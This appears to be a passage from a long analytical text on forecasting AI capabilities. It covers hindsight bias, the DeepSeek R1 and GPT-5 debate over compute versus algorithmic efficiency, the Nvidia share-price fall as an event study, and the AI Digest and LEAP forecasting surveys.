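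Even when the training compute is known, its conversion to capability is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that ten times as much compute added 0.41 units within the first generation of Meta's Llama models, 0.46 within the second and 0.28 within Llama 3.1. These gains ranged from six to ten months of progress on the usual trend. Their estimates of how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year range from no reduction to a factor of 50. The blogger who had predicted GPT-4's MMLU score from its estimated compute was off by 7 points, even though GPT-4 was a familiar kind of model.

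### Asking people afterwards

Asking specialists afterwards what they had expected is unreliable, because people cannot easily set aside what they now know. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 with a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He listed four possible outcomes and told some readers that one of them had occurred, choosing a different one for each group. Each group gave the outcome it was told a higher probability than readers who were told none, even when asked to answer as if they had not been told.

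Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then tested how well people remember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, students estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. Afterwards the researchers asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for events they believed had not. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

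Hindsight bias makes people remember giving o3's result a higher probability than they did, so interviews will understate the surprise. The effect is largest for improbable results. If a specialist gave o3's score a 1% chance beforehand and now recalls 11%, the surprisal appears to be 3.2 bits instead of 6.6. If the same 10-point error turns 40% into 50%, the surprisal changes only from 1.3 bits to 1.0.

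A writer who wants to show that o3 changed everything may err in the other direction and understate what people had expected. Researchers can reduce both problems by asking respondents for messages, bets or plans from before the announcement. They can also ask about matters the result did not settle, such as how much computing respondents had thought a laboratory would spend on one test.

### Asking a language model

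A language model cannot remember events from after its training data ends, so in principle it has no hindsight bias about them. *Look Before You Leap* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models can predict benchmark scores. The researchers collected 2,290 results from research papers, removed the dataset names and all scores from the descriptions, and asked models to guess each score on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the results, 1,523 came from papers that appeared in 2025, after the models' training data ended.

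On these newer results, GPT-5's predictions missed by 14.6 points on average, compared with 23.0 for guessing the average score every time. Its confidence also gave some indication of its accuracy, since its average error fell to 9.9 points on a subset where it was most confident.

OpenAI gives GPT-5's knowledge cutoff as 30 September 2024, so an analyst could in principle use it to estimate what to expect from o3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the later stages of its training could have included hints of what happened after the cutoff. A model released before 20 December 2024, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5, avoids that risk but predicts less well. Its larger version missed the 2025 results by an average of 19.5 points, only slightly better than guessing the mean. A normal distribution with that average error has a standard deviation of 24 points. If it were centred on 62%, even o3's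 top score of 87.5% would fall at the 85th percentile and look fairly ordinary.

The test by Park and colleagues also differs from a backcast for o3 because it mostly covered existing models on unfamiliar tasks, while the backcast would cover a future model on a familiar benchmark. A model might be good at predicting which tasks are hard but poor at predicting how fast AI is improving. An analyst would also have to turn off the model's web search, since one article about o3 would reveal the answer.

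### The August 2026 audit of the evidence

Every backcast depends on the quality of the public record. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but ended up auditing the data. Of the 62 AI systems in his sample, which runs to 12 August 2026, he found estimates of training compute for 43 and METR time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, for 26. Only seven systems had both.

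All 35 systems whose developers let anyone download them had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon and 8 had a compute estimate. An analyst who wants to predict capability from compute therefore has only seven systems with both figures, from a few companies over a short period. The figures are not missing at random, because companies choose whether to disclose them.

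Changes to benchmarks cause a different problem. METR revised its time-horizon test in January 2026, and seven systems in Costa's sample had results on both versions. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so if one model's horizon had been eight times another's, it became about twelve times as long. Joining the two series would create a false acceleration. The estimate is rough because so few systems overlap, and its 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems.

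ARC-AGI-1's successor is an extreme case. *ARC-AGI-2* lists scores on both versions, and scores that differ on the first all fall within a narrow band on the newer, harder test.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARChitects | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3 (released version, medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o1-pro (low) | 23.3% | 0.9% |
| Winner of the 2020 competition | 17.0% | 1.6% |

The 2020 program scores higher than o1-pro on the new test but lower on the old one. The benchmark's creators regard scores below 5% as mostly noise, so no formula could convert scores on one test into scores on the other.

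Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record came from METR's time-horizon programme. Because of this concentration, the 16 sources behind the results were equivalent to fewer than two equally large independent ones. If METR's tasks favour some kind of model, all 52 results share that error, and a trend fitted to them will look far more certain than it is.

Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and he selected the 62 systems himself, so the percentages describe his sample and not the whole field. His point about repeated sources still applies to o3. Many articles reported that the model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, but all took the figure from OpenAI's announcement. Until Epoch tested the released model in April 2025, the only public measurement came from OpenAI, which was selling the model.

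## DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 in 2025: surprise about compute or about efficiency

Two releases in 2025 surprised people more by how little training compute the models seemed to need than by what they could do. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a reasoning model called R1 on 20 January. A week later Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and Epoch AI later estimated that its training had taken less compute than that of GPT-4.5, the model before it. Analysts have to separate surprise about compute from surprise about efficiency, which they cannot do from a benchmark score alone.

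### Two sources of improvement

A developer can improve a model by using more training compute or by getting more capability out of each unit of it, which is algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows by a factor *C* in a year and efficiency by a factor *A*, the model improves as much as it would have with *C* × *A* times the compute and no new methods. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so the two contributions add up:

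$$\log(C \times A) = \log C + \log A$$

The surprises add up in the same way. With hats for the forecasts,

$$\text{total surprise} = (\log C - \log \hat{C}) + (\log A - \log \hat{A})$$

Suppose forecasters expected 5 times the compute and 3 times the efficiency, but developers used only twice the compute and achieved 7.5 times the efficiency. The table shows each change in doublings.

| | Expected | Actual | Surprise (doublings) |
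|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× (2.3 doublings) | 2× (1.0) | −1.3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× (1.6) | 7.5× (2.9) | +1.3 |
| Both together | 15× (3.9) | 15× (3.9) | 0 |

The model scores exactly what forecasters expected, but they overestimated its compute and underestimated its efficiency. If both forecasts had a standard deviation of one doubling, compute was at the 9th percentile and efficiency at the 91st.

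How the gain divides between compute and efficiency affects the next forecast. If both growth rates return to what forecasters expected, 5× for compute and 3× for efficiency, next year's gain is again 15-fold. If compute growth recovers to 5× and efficiency growth stays at 7.5×, the gain is 37.5-fold. If compute growth stays at 2× and efficiency growth drops back to 3×, the gain is only 6-fold.

Deciding between these cases requires knowing why each rate changed. Compute growth depends on money, chips and electricity, and a company that chose to train a small model can train a large one later. An efficiency gain may come from a single discovery that nobody can repeat. Unlike a large data centre, it can also spread to competitors through papers and staff.

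### How fast efficiency was improving

To say whether a cheap model is a surprise, an analyst needs to know how much cheaper models usually get in a year. Ho and colleagues estimated this from the capability scores they had calculated for 179 models. They assumed that

$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

where *F* is training compute and *b* measures the quality of the developer's methods. They first estimated *k* within families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the models in each family with the same recipe and varied mainly the compute. The average was 0.168. They then attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to *b*, which rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

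The estimate is very sensitive to *k*. The Llama 2 family gives a 4-fold fall per year, and Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold fall. Ho and colleagues distrust the 20-fold figure but found no good reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to a 9-fold fall per year, with a range from 3 to 40.

### DeepSeek-V3 against the trend

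DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a model it had released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a weaker version of Nvidia's best chip at the time. This took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments. V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, 2.1 points above GPT-4.

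Whether this cost was surprising depends on the model used for comparison. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites the Stanford AI Index's estimate of about $79 million for GPT-4's compute, about 14 times the cost of V3. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about 28 months before V3 came out, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.1 a year, slower than most estimates of the trend.

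The newsletter Understanding AI compares V3 with the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta had released only five months earlier. Training the Llama model took around 30 million chip-hours, nearly 11 times as many as V3. That implies an improvement of about 300-fold a year, which is not a believable trend.

The comparison with GPT-4 understates the gain because V3 was the better model, and the comparison with Llama exaggerates it because Meta's model was expensive for its quality. A forecaster should start from the most efficient earlier models of similar ability.

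Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025. He started from his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost "a few $10M's" to train, and which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier. His argument has three steps:

1. The cost of a given capability falls about 4-fold a year, so an equally good model should by then have cost 3 to 4 times less.
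2. V3 was worse than Sonnet by an amount that he valued at a factor of 2 in training cost.
3. A model like V3 should therefore cost about 8 times less than Sonnet, and V3 was "on-trend at best".

Amodei's conclusion depends on Sonnet's cost, which he did not disclose. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper and somewhat behind the trend, while at $50 million it was 9 times cheaper and slightly ahead. V3 matches the trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million. The conclusion also depends on the factor of 2, his own judgement, which he called generous to DeepSeek. Without it, the trend predicts a model only 3 to 4 times cheaper, so V3 would be ahead even if Sonnet cost $30 million. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China, so readers have reason to want independent evidence.

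Some of that evidence supports him. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies ordinary scaling formulas to V3. From the model's 671 billion parameters and the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, it predicts 13.4 trillion tokens of training text and 2.5 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.8 million chip-hours. This makes DeepSeek's compute figure credible, though it does not test how capable V3 was for that compute. The journalist Albergotti also wrote in *The real DeepSeek revelation* (January 2025) that researchers took large efficiency gains for granted and that OpenAI was already using some of DeepSeek's ideas.

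Taboga is more cautious. DeepSeek reported most of its cost figures itself, and later analyses raised doubts about them.

Sources also disagree about what made V3 efficient. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by pushing engineers there to use limited computing power more efficiently. Amodei replies that DeepSeek was not much short of chips. It reportedly had 50,000 of the same generation, which he guessed was a third to a half as many as the major American companies had. If Brookings is right, compute and efficiency surprises should tend to have opposite signs, as they do in the table above, because a shortage of compute stimulates efficiency gains. A forecaster who treated the two as independent would then overstate the uncertainty in total progress.

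### What R1 added

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned without worked solutions written by people. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and DeepSeek's method scored each attempt relative to the others at the same question. If 4 of the 16 were right, each right answer scored 1.7 standard deviations above the group's average and each wrong one 0.6 below it. The training then made answers like the right ones more likely. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

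The finished R1 scored 79.8% on this exam and 97.3% on 500 of the MATH problems, about the same as OpenAI's o1. It was no surprise that a model could reach these scores, because OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024 and announced the stronger o3 that December.

R1's price was a much larger surprise. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, 27 times as much. A trend of 4-fold a year would explain only about a 1.6-fold fall over the four months between the two releases. But a price includes the seller's profit. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the learned parameters, so any company could run the model and compete to sell access to it. Part of the 27-fold gap therefore reflected OpenAI's profit margin rather than better algorithms.

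Taboga gives the compute cost of R1's reinforcement-learning stage as about $294,000, roughly 5% of the stated cost of V3. Amodei attributes R1's low cost to when DeepSeek trained it. Companies had only just begun to use this kind of training, so raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million still produced a huge gain. In his account, several companies could match each other for a while, and then their costs would rise.

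*Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* reposts Amodei's essay on LessWrong, where a reader objected that he had passed over R1-Zero, which ARC Prize considered significantly more important than R1. The reader asked whether the large laboratories already knew that a model could learn to reason without human examples. If they did, R1-Zero was news only to outsiders. Understanding AI reports that many people had assumed o1 needed large numbers of detailed solutions written by experts, so R1-Zero's method surprised them.

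### Nvidia's fall as an event study

Share prices offer another measure of the surprise. An event study compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return it would have been expected to have anyway:

$$\text{abnormal return} = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

*R* is the share's return and *R<sub>m</sub>* is the market's. The constants α, the share's usual drift, and β, its usual response to the market, come from earlier data.

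Nvidia fell 17.0% on 27 January 2025. Hansen and Alpert (2025) report in *AI Stock Rout* that the wider American market fell 1.45%. If Nvidia usually moves twice as far as the market and α is close to zero, the market accounts for 2.9 points of the fall and the abnormal return is about −14%. If Nvidia's abnormal returns normally have a standard deviation of 3 points a day, that is 4.7 standard deviations below zero. The news also caused part of the market's fall, because Nvidia is a large part of the index.

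Stock movements after the news suggest investors concluded that AI would become cheaper for its users and that its developers would need fewer chips. An index of chipmakers fell 9.1%. Meta, which buys huge numbers of AI chips, rose 1.9%, and Amazon rose 0.2%, although Alphabet fell 4.2%. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that American firms with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to other firms around the release.

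Understanding AI doubts that DeepSeek caused the fall. Its writer suspects that traders had been tipped off about Donald Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which Trump announced later that day. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fell 12% and did not fall again after the announcement, as one would expect if the tariffs were already priced in. But Hansen and Alpert report that electricity companies also fell sharply, which a chip tariff is unlikely to explain and a drop in expected demand from data centres would explain well. TSMC also makes AMD's chips, yet AMD's shares fell only 6%. The DeepSeek explanation fits better, though Taboga warns that earnings reports also affected prices and that the falls are not estimates of DeepSeek's effect.

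An analyst can convert a price change into a change in belief by assuming two scenarios. Suppose that Nvidia would lose half its value if efficient models made demand for chips collapse, and that investors had given this a 10% chance. An abnormal fall of 14% means that they raised it to about 37%. To justify that increase, the news would have to be about five times as likely if demand was going to collapse as if it was not. An on-trend V3 was about equally likely in either case, so it should hardly have changed the probability, and Amodei called the fall "baffling".

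Later events went against the pessimists. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Demand for chips depends on both how much people use AI and how much computing each use takes, and use grew faster than efficiency. Investors were not necessarily irrational on the day, because someone who gave a collapse a 37% chance still thought it unlikely.

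### Why investors reacted late

When Nvidia's stock fell, V3's cost had been public for a month and R1 had been out for a week. If prices reflected all public information immediately, the cost figure should have moved them in December.

Some specialists had reacted earlier. Albergotti reports that OpenAI's head of global policy told him more than two weeks before the fall, and so before R1's release, that DeepSeek's success was the AI industry's "Sputnik moment". Others paid less attention to V3 because several companies had already released good open models.

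Three things then brought DeepSeek to a wider audience. On 21 January, Trump announced a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest up to $500 billion in AI data centres, which made a $6 million model look like evidence that such spending was unnecessary. Over the following weekend, more than a million people downloaded DeepSeek's app, and predictions of ruin for AI companies spread on social media. By 27 January the app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American chart, and *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) places the peak of public attention on that date rather than the release date. Amodei suspects that the app was popular partly because R1, unlike o1, showed users its reasoning.

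The figures did not change between December and 27 January, but many more investors learned of them. Most of the surprise therefore came in December for specialists and at the end of January for typical investors.

The delay is a problem for event studies because their results depend on the date chosen. The calendar in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists both the date R1 was released and the date the market recognized it, and the study uses the release date. The fall came five trading days later, so a study covering only the first two or three days would miss it.

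The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 at a price close to those of the leading American models. According to Taboga, investors reacted almost immediately, and the biggest losers were other Chinese AI developers. Zhipu AI's shares fell 35.1%, while Nvidia's fell only 4.6%. K3 was evidence of one more strong competitor, whereas R1 had seemed to be evidence about how much computing AI would need. Both periods contained other major news, including renewed war between the United States and Iran in July 2026.

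### GPT-5's smaller training run

OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model as for the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025.

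Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. Until 2024, developers spent about 100 times as much on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, as on the training that follows. The kind of reinforcement learning used for o1 made the later stage far more valuable. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new training give the same performance as $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old. OpenAI could have applied the new training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time, and competitors were catching up.

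Ho and colleagues give GPT-4 a capability score of 1.60 and GPT-5 a score of 2.65 at its high setting, a gain of 1.05 units in 2.4 years. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-5 used three times as much, the formula from Ho and colleagues divides the gain as follows, relative to a forecast of the usual 100-fold increase in compute and average efficiency growth.

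| Source of the gain | Expected (units) | Actual (units) | Surprise (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +0.77 | +0.18 | −0.59 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | +0.71 | +0.87 | +0.15 |
| Total | +1.49 | +1.05 | −0.44 |

GPT-5 would have fallen short of this forecaster's expectations by nearly ten months of normal progress. The whole shortfall comes from compute, and efficiency was slightly better than expected. GPT-5 is therefore poor evidence that training on more compute had stopped working, because OpenAI had not tried it.

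The disappointment with GPT-5 also depends on what people expected from its name. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025 with a capability of 2.51, and GPT-5 added 0.14 units in under four months. The usual trend would have added 0.17, so someone who had followed each release had little reason to be surprised.

GPT-4.5 was the real test of a larger pretraining run, with about 10 times GPT-4's pretraining compute. It did at least as well as expected from the extra compute, but worse than expected once efficiency gains are included. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used the Llama 3 models to estimate the expected improvement from compute and found GPT-4.5 at or above that estimate. By Ho and colleagues' figures, 10 times the compute should have raised GPT-4's score from 1.60 to 1.99, and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. Two years of efficiency gains should have added another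 0.59, but nearly all of that was missing. This is probably because much of the progress in those years came from reinforcement learning for reasoning, which OpenAI did not use for GPT-4.5.

Public reactions to GPT-5 and R1 were almost opposite. *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* complains that people in Washington were deciding that GPT-5 was a failure and AI would not improve much more, though it was the best model of its kind and the stock market had "shrugged it off". Investors had taken R1's low cost in January as a reason to expect less spending on chips, while some policymakers took GPT-5, also relatively cheap, as a reason in August to expect less progress. Both inferences leave out the possibility that developers will combine the new efficiency with more compute.

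Epoch AI expected that to happen with GPT-6. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would soon match the compute for pretraining, and further growth would require a larger total budget. Epoch AI acknowledged that shortages of good training data and practice tasks could prevent this.

### Why the split is hard to measure

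Most developers of closed models do not publish their training compute. Costa found no compute estimate for any closed system in his sample released in 2026. Because efficiency is whatever compute does not explain, underestimating compute overstates efficiency, and vice versa. If GPT-5 used 10 times GPT-4's compute instead of 3 times, the implied efficiency growth drops from 8.6-fold to 5.2-fold a year.

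A second problem is that training compute leaves out the compute used to answer questions. GPT-5's high score comes from long reasoning before each answer, which lets a developer spend less on training and more on each use. If only training compute is measured, this looks like an efficiency gain. Token prices don't fully solve the problem, because models use different numbers of tokens. Kimi K3's output price in 2026 was half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Taboga shows that running the same tests on Kimi K3 cost only 29% less.

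Most of the work also happens outside the final run. Amodei estimated that DeepSeek's reported stock of chips had cost around $1 billion, nearly 180 times the stated cost of V3. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even as its flagship's final run shrank. Developers find better algorithms through experiments, so some of what counts as efficiency in the formula is compute that a company used earlier. If spending on experiments stopped growing, efficiency would probably improve more slowly.

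A model's compute figure can also leave out compute used to train other models that it learned from. DeepSeek used R1-series models to teach V3 some of their reasoning, and a large model can write training text for a small one. Epoch AI asks whether the larger model's compute should then count towards the smaller one's, and there is no agreed answer.

The efficiency trend is too uncertain to make most results surprising. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 6 times a year, with a range of 1 to 50, which corresponds roughly to a bell curve on a log scale with a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms. On that curve, V3's 3.1-fold annual improvement on GPT-4 is at about the 25th percentile, and GPT-5's 8.6-fold annual improvement is at about the 64th. A model would have to improve on its predecessors by more than 30-fold a year to pass the 95th. Single models can also depart from the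 average rate, which widens the range further. GPT-5's compute surprise is much easier to establish, because the old pattern implied 100 times GPT-4's compute, while GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which had used about 10 times as much as GPT-4 for pretraining.

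## Annual surveys and standing panels: AI Digest and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Analysts had to reconstruct much of what people had expected of o3, R1 and GPT-5. Two projects collect forecasts on a schedule, so a prior with a known date already exists when a model comes out. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, runs a yearly survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which held the 2022 tournament, has surveyed a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about once a month since June 2025. In both projects, a major result appeared while people were still submitting forecasts.

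### AI Digest's 421 volunteers

AI Digest found its forecasters mostly through its posts on X and its newsletter, so they already followed AI. According to Epoch AI, 421 people took part in the survey for 2025. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

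Such a group is a demanding baseline, because a result that was higher than even they expected should have surprised most other people more.

Forecasters' views about the long run had little bearing on their accuracy. Those who expected such machines by 2030 tended to make higher benchmark forecasts and scored slightly worse on average, but the difference in scores was small enough to be due to chance.

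The table covers the survey's numerical questions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, where a score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code and 1 means performance equal to that of human experts. Respondents could also add an 80% interval, and the last column gives the share of those intervals that contained the outcome.

| Question | Starting figure | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that held the outcome |
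|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | – | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | – | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | – | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

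Of the 906 intervals, 702 (77%) contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected of well-calibrated forecasters, whereas the forecasters in the 2021 contest were much too confident. But fewer than four in ten answers included a usable interval, and the people who gave one may have been the more careful forecasters. The 906 intervals also concern only seven outcomes, so they are much weaker evidence of good calibration than their number suggests.

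Some outcomes in the table are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench figure comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested two strong rivals, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the 24.5% and 72.6% scores are not from quite the same test. The survey's organisers raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after Epoch AI published its analysis, so the 86% in the last column may be based on the older figure.

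Respondents underestimated the best Cybench score partly because many of them expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking benchmark, for fear of scrutiny. They lowered their forecasts, but the companies published anyway. A question about the best published score combines a forecast of ability with a forecast of disclosure, and the 20-point gap does not show how much each contributed.

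### How o3 split one survey into two

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The SWE-bench Verified record rose by almost 17 points and the FrontierMath record by 22. AI Digest did not update the reference figures on its form until several weeks after the survey opened, and some people who gave low forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were still reasoning from the old figure of 55%.

The same median can therefore imply very different expectations. A forecaster who predicted 88% from a baseline of 55% expected models to eliminate 73% of their remaining errors, while one who made the same prediction from the later baseline of 71.7% expected them to eliminate 58%. Models actually eliminated 33% of the errors remaining at the later baseline.

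On FrontierMath, Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before o3's announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. The medians were about 28% and 45% if those percentages are proportions of the result, or about 11% and 51% if they are percentage points. Either way, the overall median of 40% combined forecasts from people who had not seen o3's score with forecasts from people who had, so its accuracy is little evidence of how well either group understood the pace of progress.

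The FrontierMath comparison also changes evaluators halfway. The 24% came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was only 18.7%. Suppose a forecaster predicted 40% because they expected a gain of 16 points over o3. Adding that gain to Epoch AI's o3 score gives 34.7%, so the actual gain was 6 points larger than they expected. Their forecast looks almost perfect only because the higher starting score offset the underestimated gain.

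### The misses on revenue and risk

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, where the median was $16 billion and the outcome was 1.9 times as large. Part of the error came from AI Digest's form, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $6.4 billion a year.

The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the figure on the form. The same growth from the correct baseline of $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, and the outcome was still 1.4 times that. On a logarithmic scale, the old baseline could therefore explain up to about half of the miss. It probably explains less, because anyone who noticed the August date would have allowed for four extra months of growth. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold.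 Even tripling from the correct baseline would have given only $19.2 billion.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the danger its models posed. Under its framework, OpenAI rated models in each of several areas on a four-level scale from low to critical.

| Would OpenAI raise its rating? | Median probability | Result | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.7 |
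| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.6 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 1.7 |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | – |

The three resolved questions average 1.03 bits of surprise. Answering 50% each time would have averaged exactly 1 bit, so the median respondent showed no skill here, though three questions are too few to prove much. The largest surprise came from the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents argued a model would struggle to invent a truly new threat, but the framework also rated a model high if it gave meaningful help to people with only basic training.

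### Who sits on LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute invited experts to its panel from lists of highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In the first three waves, 339 experts answered at least one survey. Of these, 119 were policy specialists, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

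Each wave has five or six questions. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year for taking part, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy.

Invitations do not remove self-selection, because people can decline. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute corrects for this by giving more weight to types of people who are under-represented among respondents. Murphy and colleagues found that weighting barely changed the results, but it can only adjust for traits that the institute recorded. If the laboratory employees who answered were less optimistic than colleagues who ignored the invitation, giving them more weight would not remove that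 bias.

Several panellists skip questions on which they have inside information, so LEAP's forecasts are closer to what well-informed outsiders expect.

### Turning several hundred answers into one prior

For most quantities, LEAP asks each person for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The institute's headline figure is usually the median expert's 50th percentile, but Murphy and colleagues also construct a distribution for the whole group. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three numbers and then average the curves. If everyone has equal weight, the variance of this pooled distribution is

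$$\text{Var}_{\text{pool}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i - \bar{\mu})^2$$

Here *μ<sub>i</sub>* and *σ<sub>i</sub>* are the mean and standard deviation of person *i*'s curve, and *μ̄* is the average of the means. The first term measures how unsure people are individually, and the second measures how much they disagree. If two experts expect scores of 20% and 40%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, both terms are 100 and the pooled standard deviation is about 14 points. On LEAP's early questions, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%.

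Whether a result counts as surprising can depend on whether it is compared with the median expert's forecast or the pooled forecast. LEAP asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, while the pool's were 7.3% and 34.6%. An outcome of 32% would be in the top quarter of the median expert's forecast but within the middle half of the pool. Murphy and colleagues caution that pooling is not necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts, since a pool of well-calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated. The pool is usually too wide, which makes outcomes look less surprising than they should.

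The institute scores each percentile separately. If someone's 75th percentile is 20% and the outcome is 30%, the penalty is 0.75 × 10, or 7.5 points. If the outcome is 10%, the penalty is 0.25 × 10, or 2.5 points. The penalties differ because a 75th percentile should be too low only a quarter of the time. Averaging this penalty over every possible percentile and doubling it gives the CRPS, so LEAP uses a rough version of that score.

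### LiveCodeBench Pro and its 15 hard problems

*LiveCodeBench Pro* is a benchmark of problems from programming contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. Its creators keep adding new problems so that models cannot have seen the answers in training. PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims* reports that the leading models solved none of the hard problems when the benchmark came out in June 2025.

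In Wave 4 of LEAP, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, experts forecast the best AI accuracy on these hard problems. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the wave closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

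A reader of that post pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems. When LEAP asked the question, the four best models had solved one problem each and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the reader argued that adding two problems to the combined total was less impressive than raising the record from one to five.

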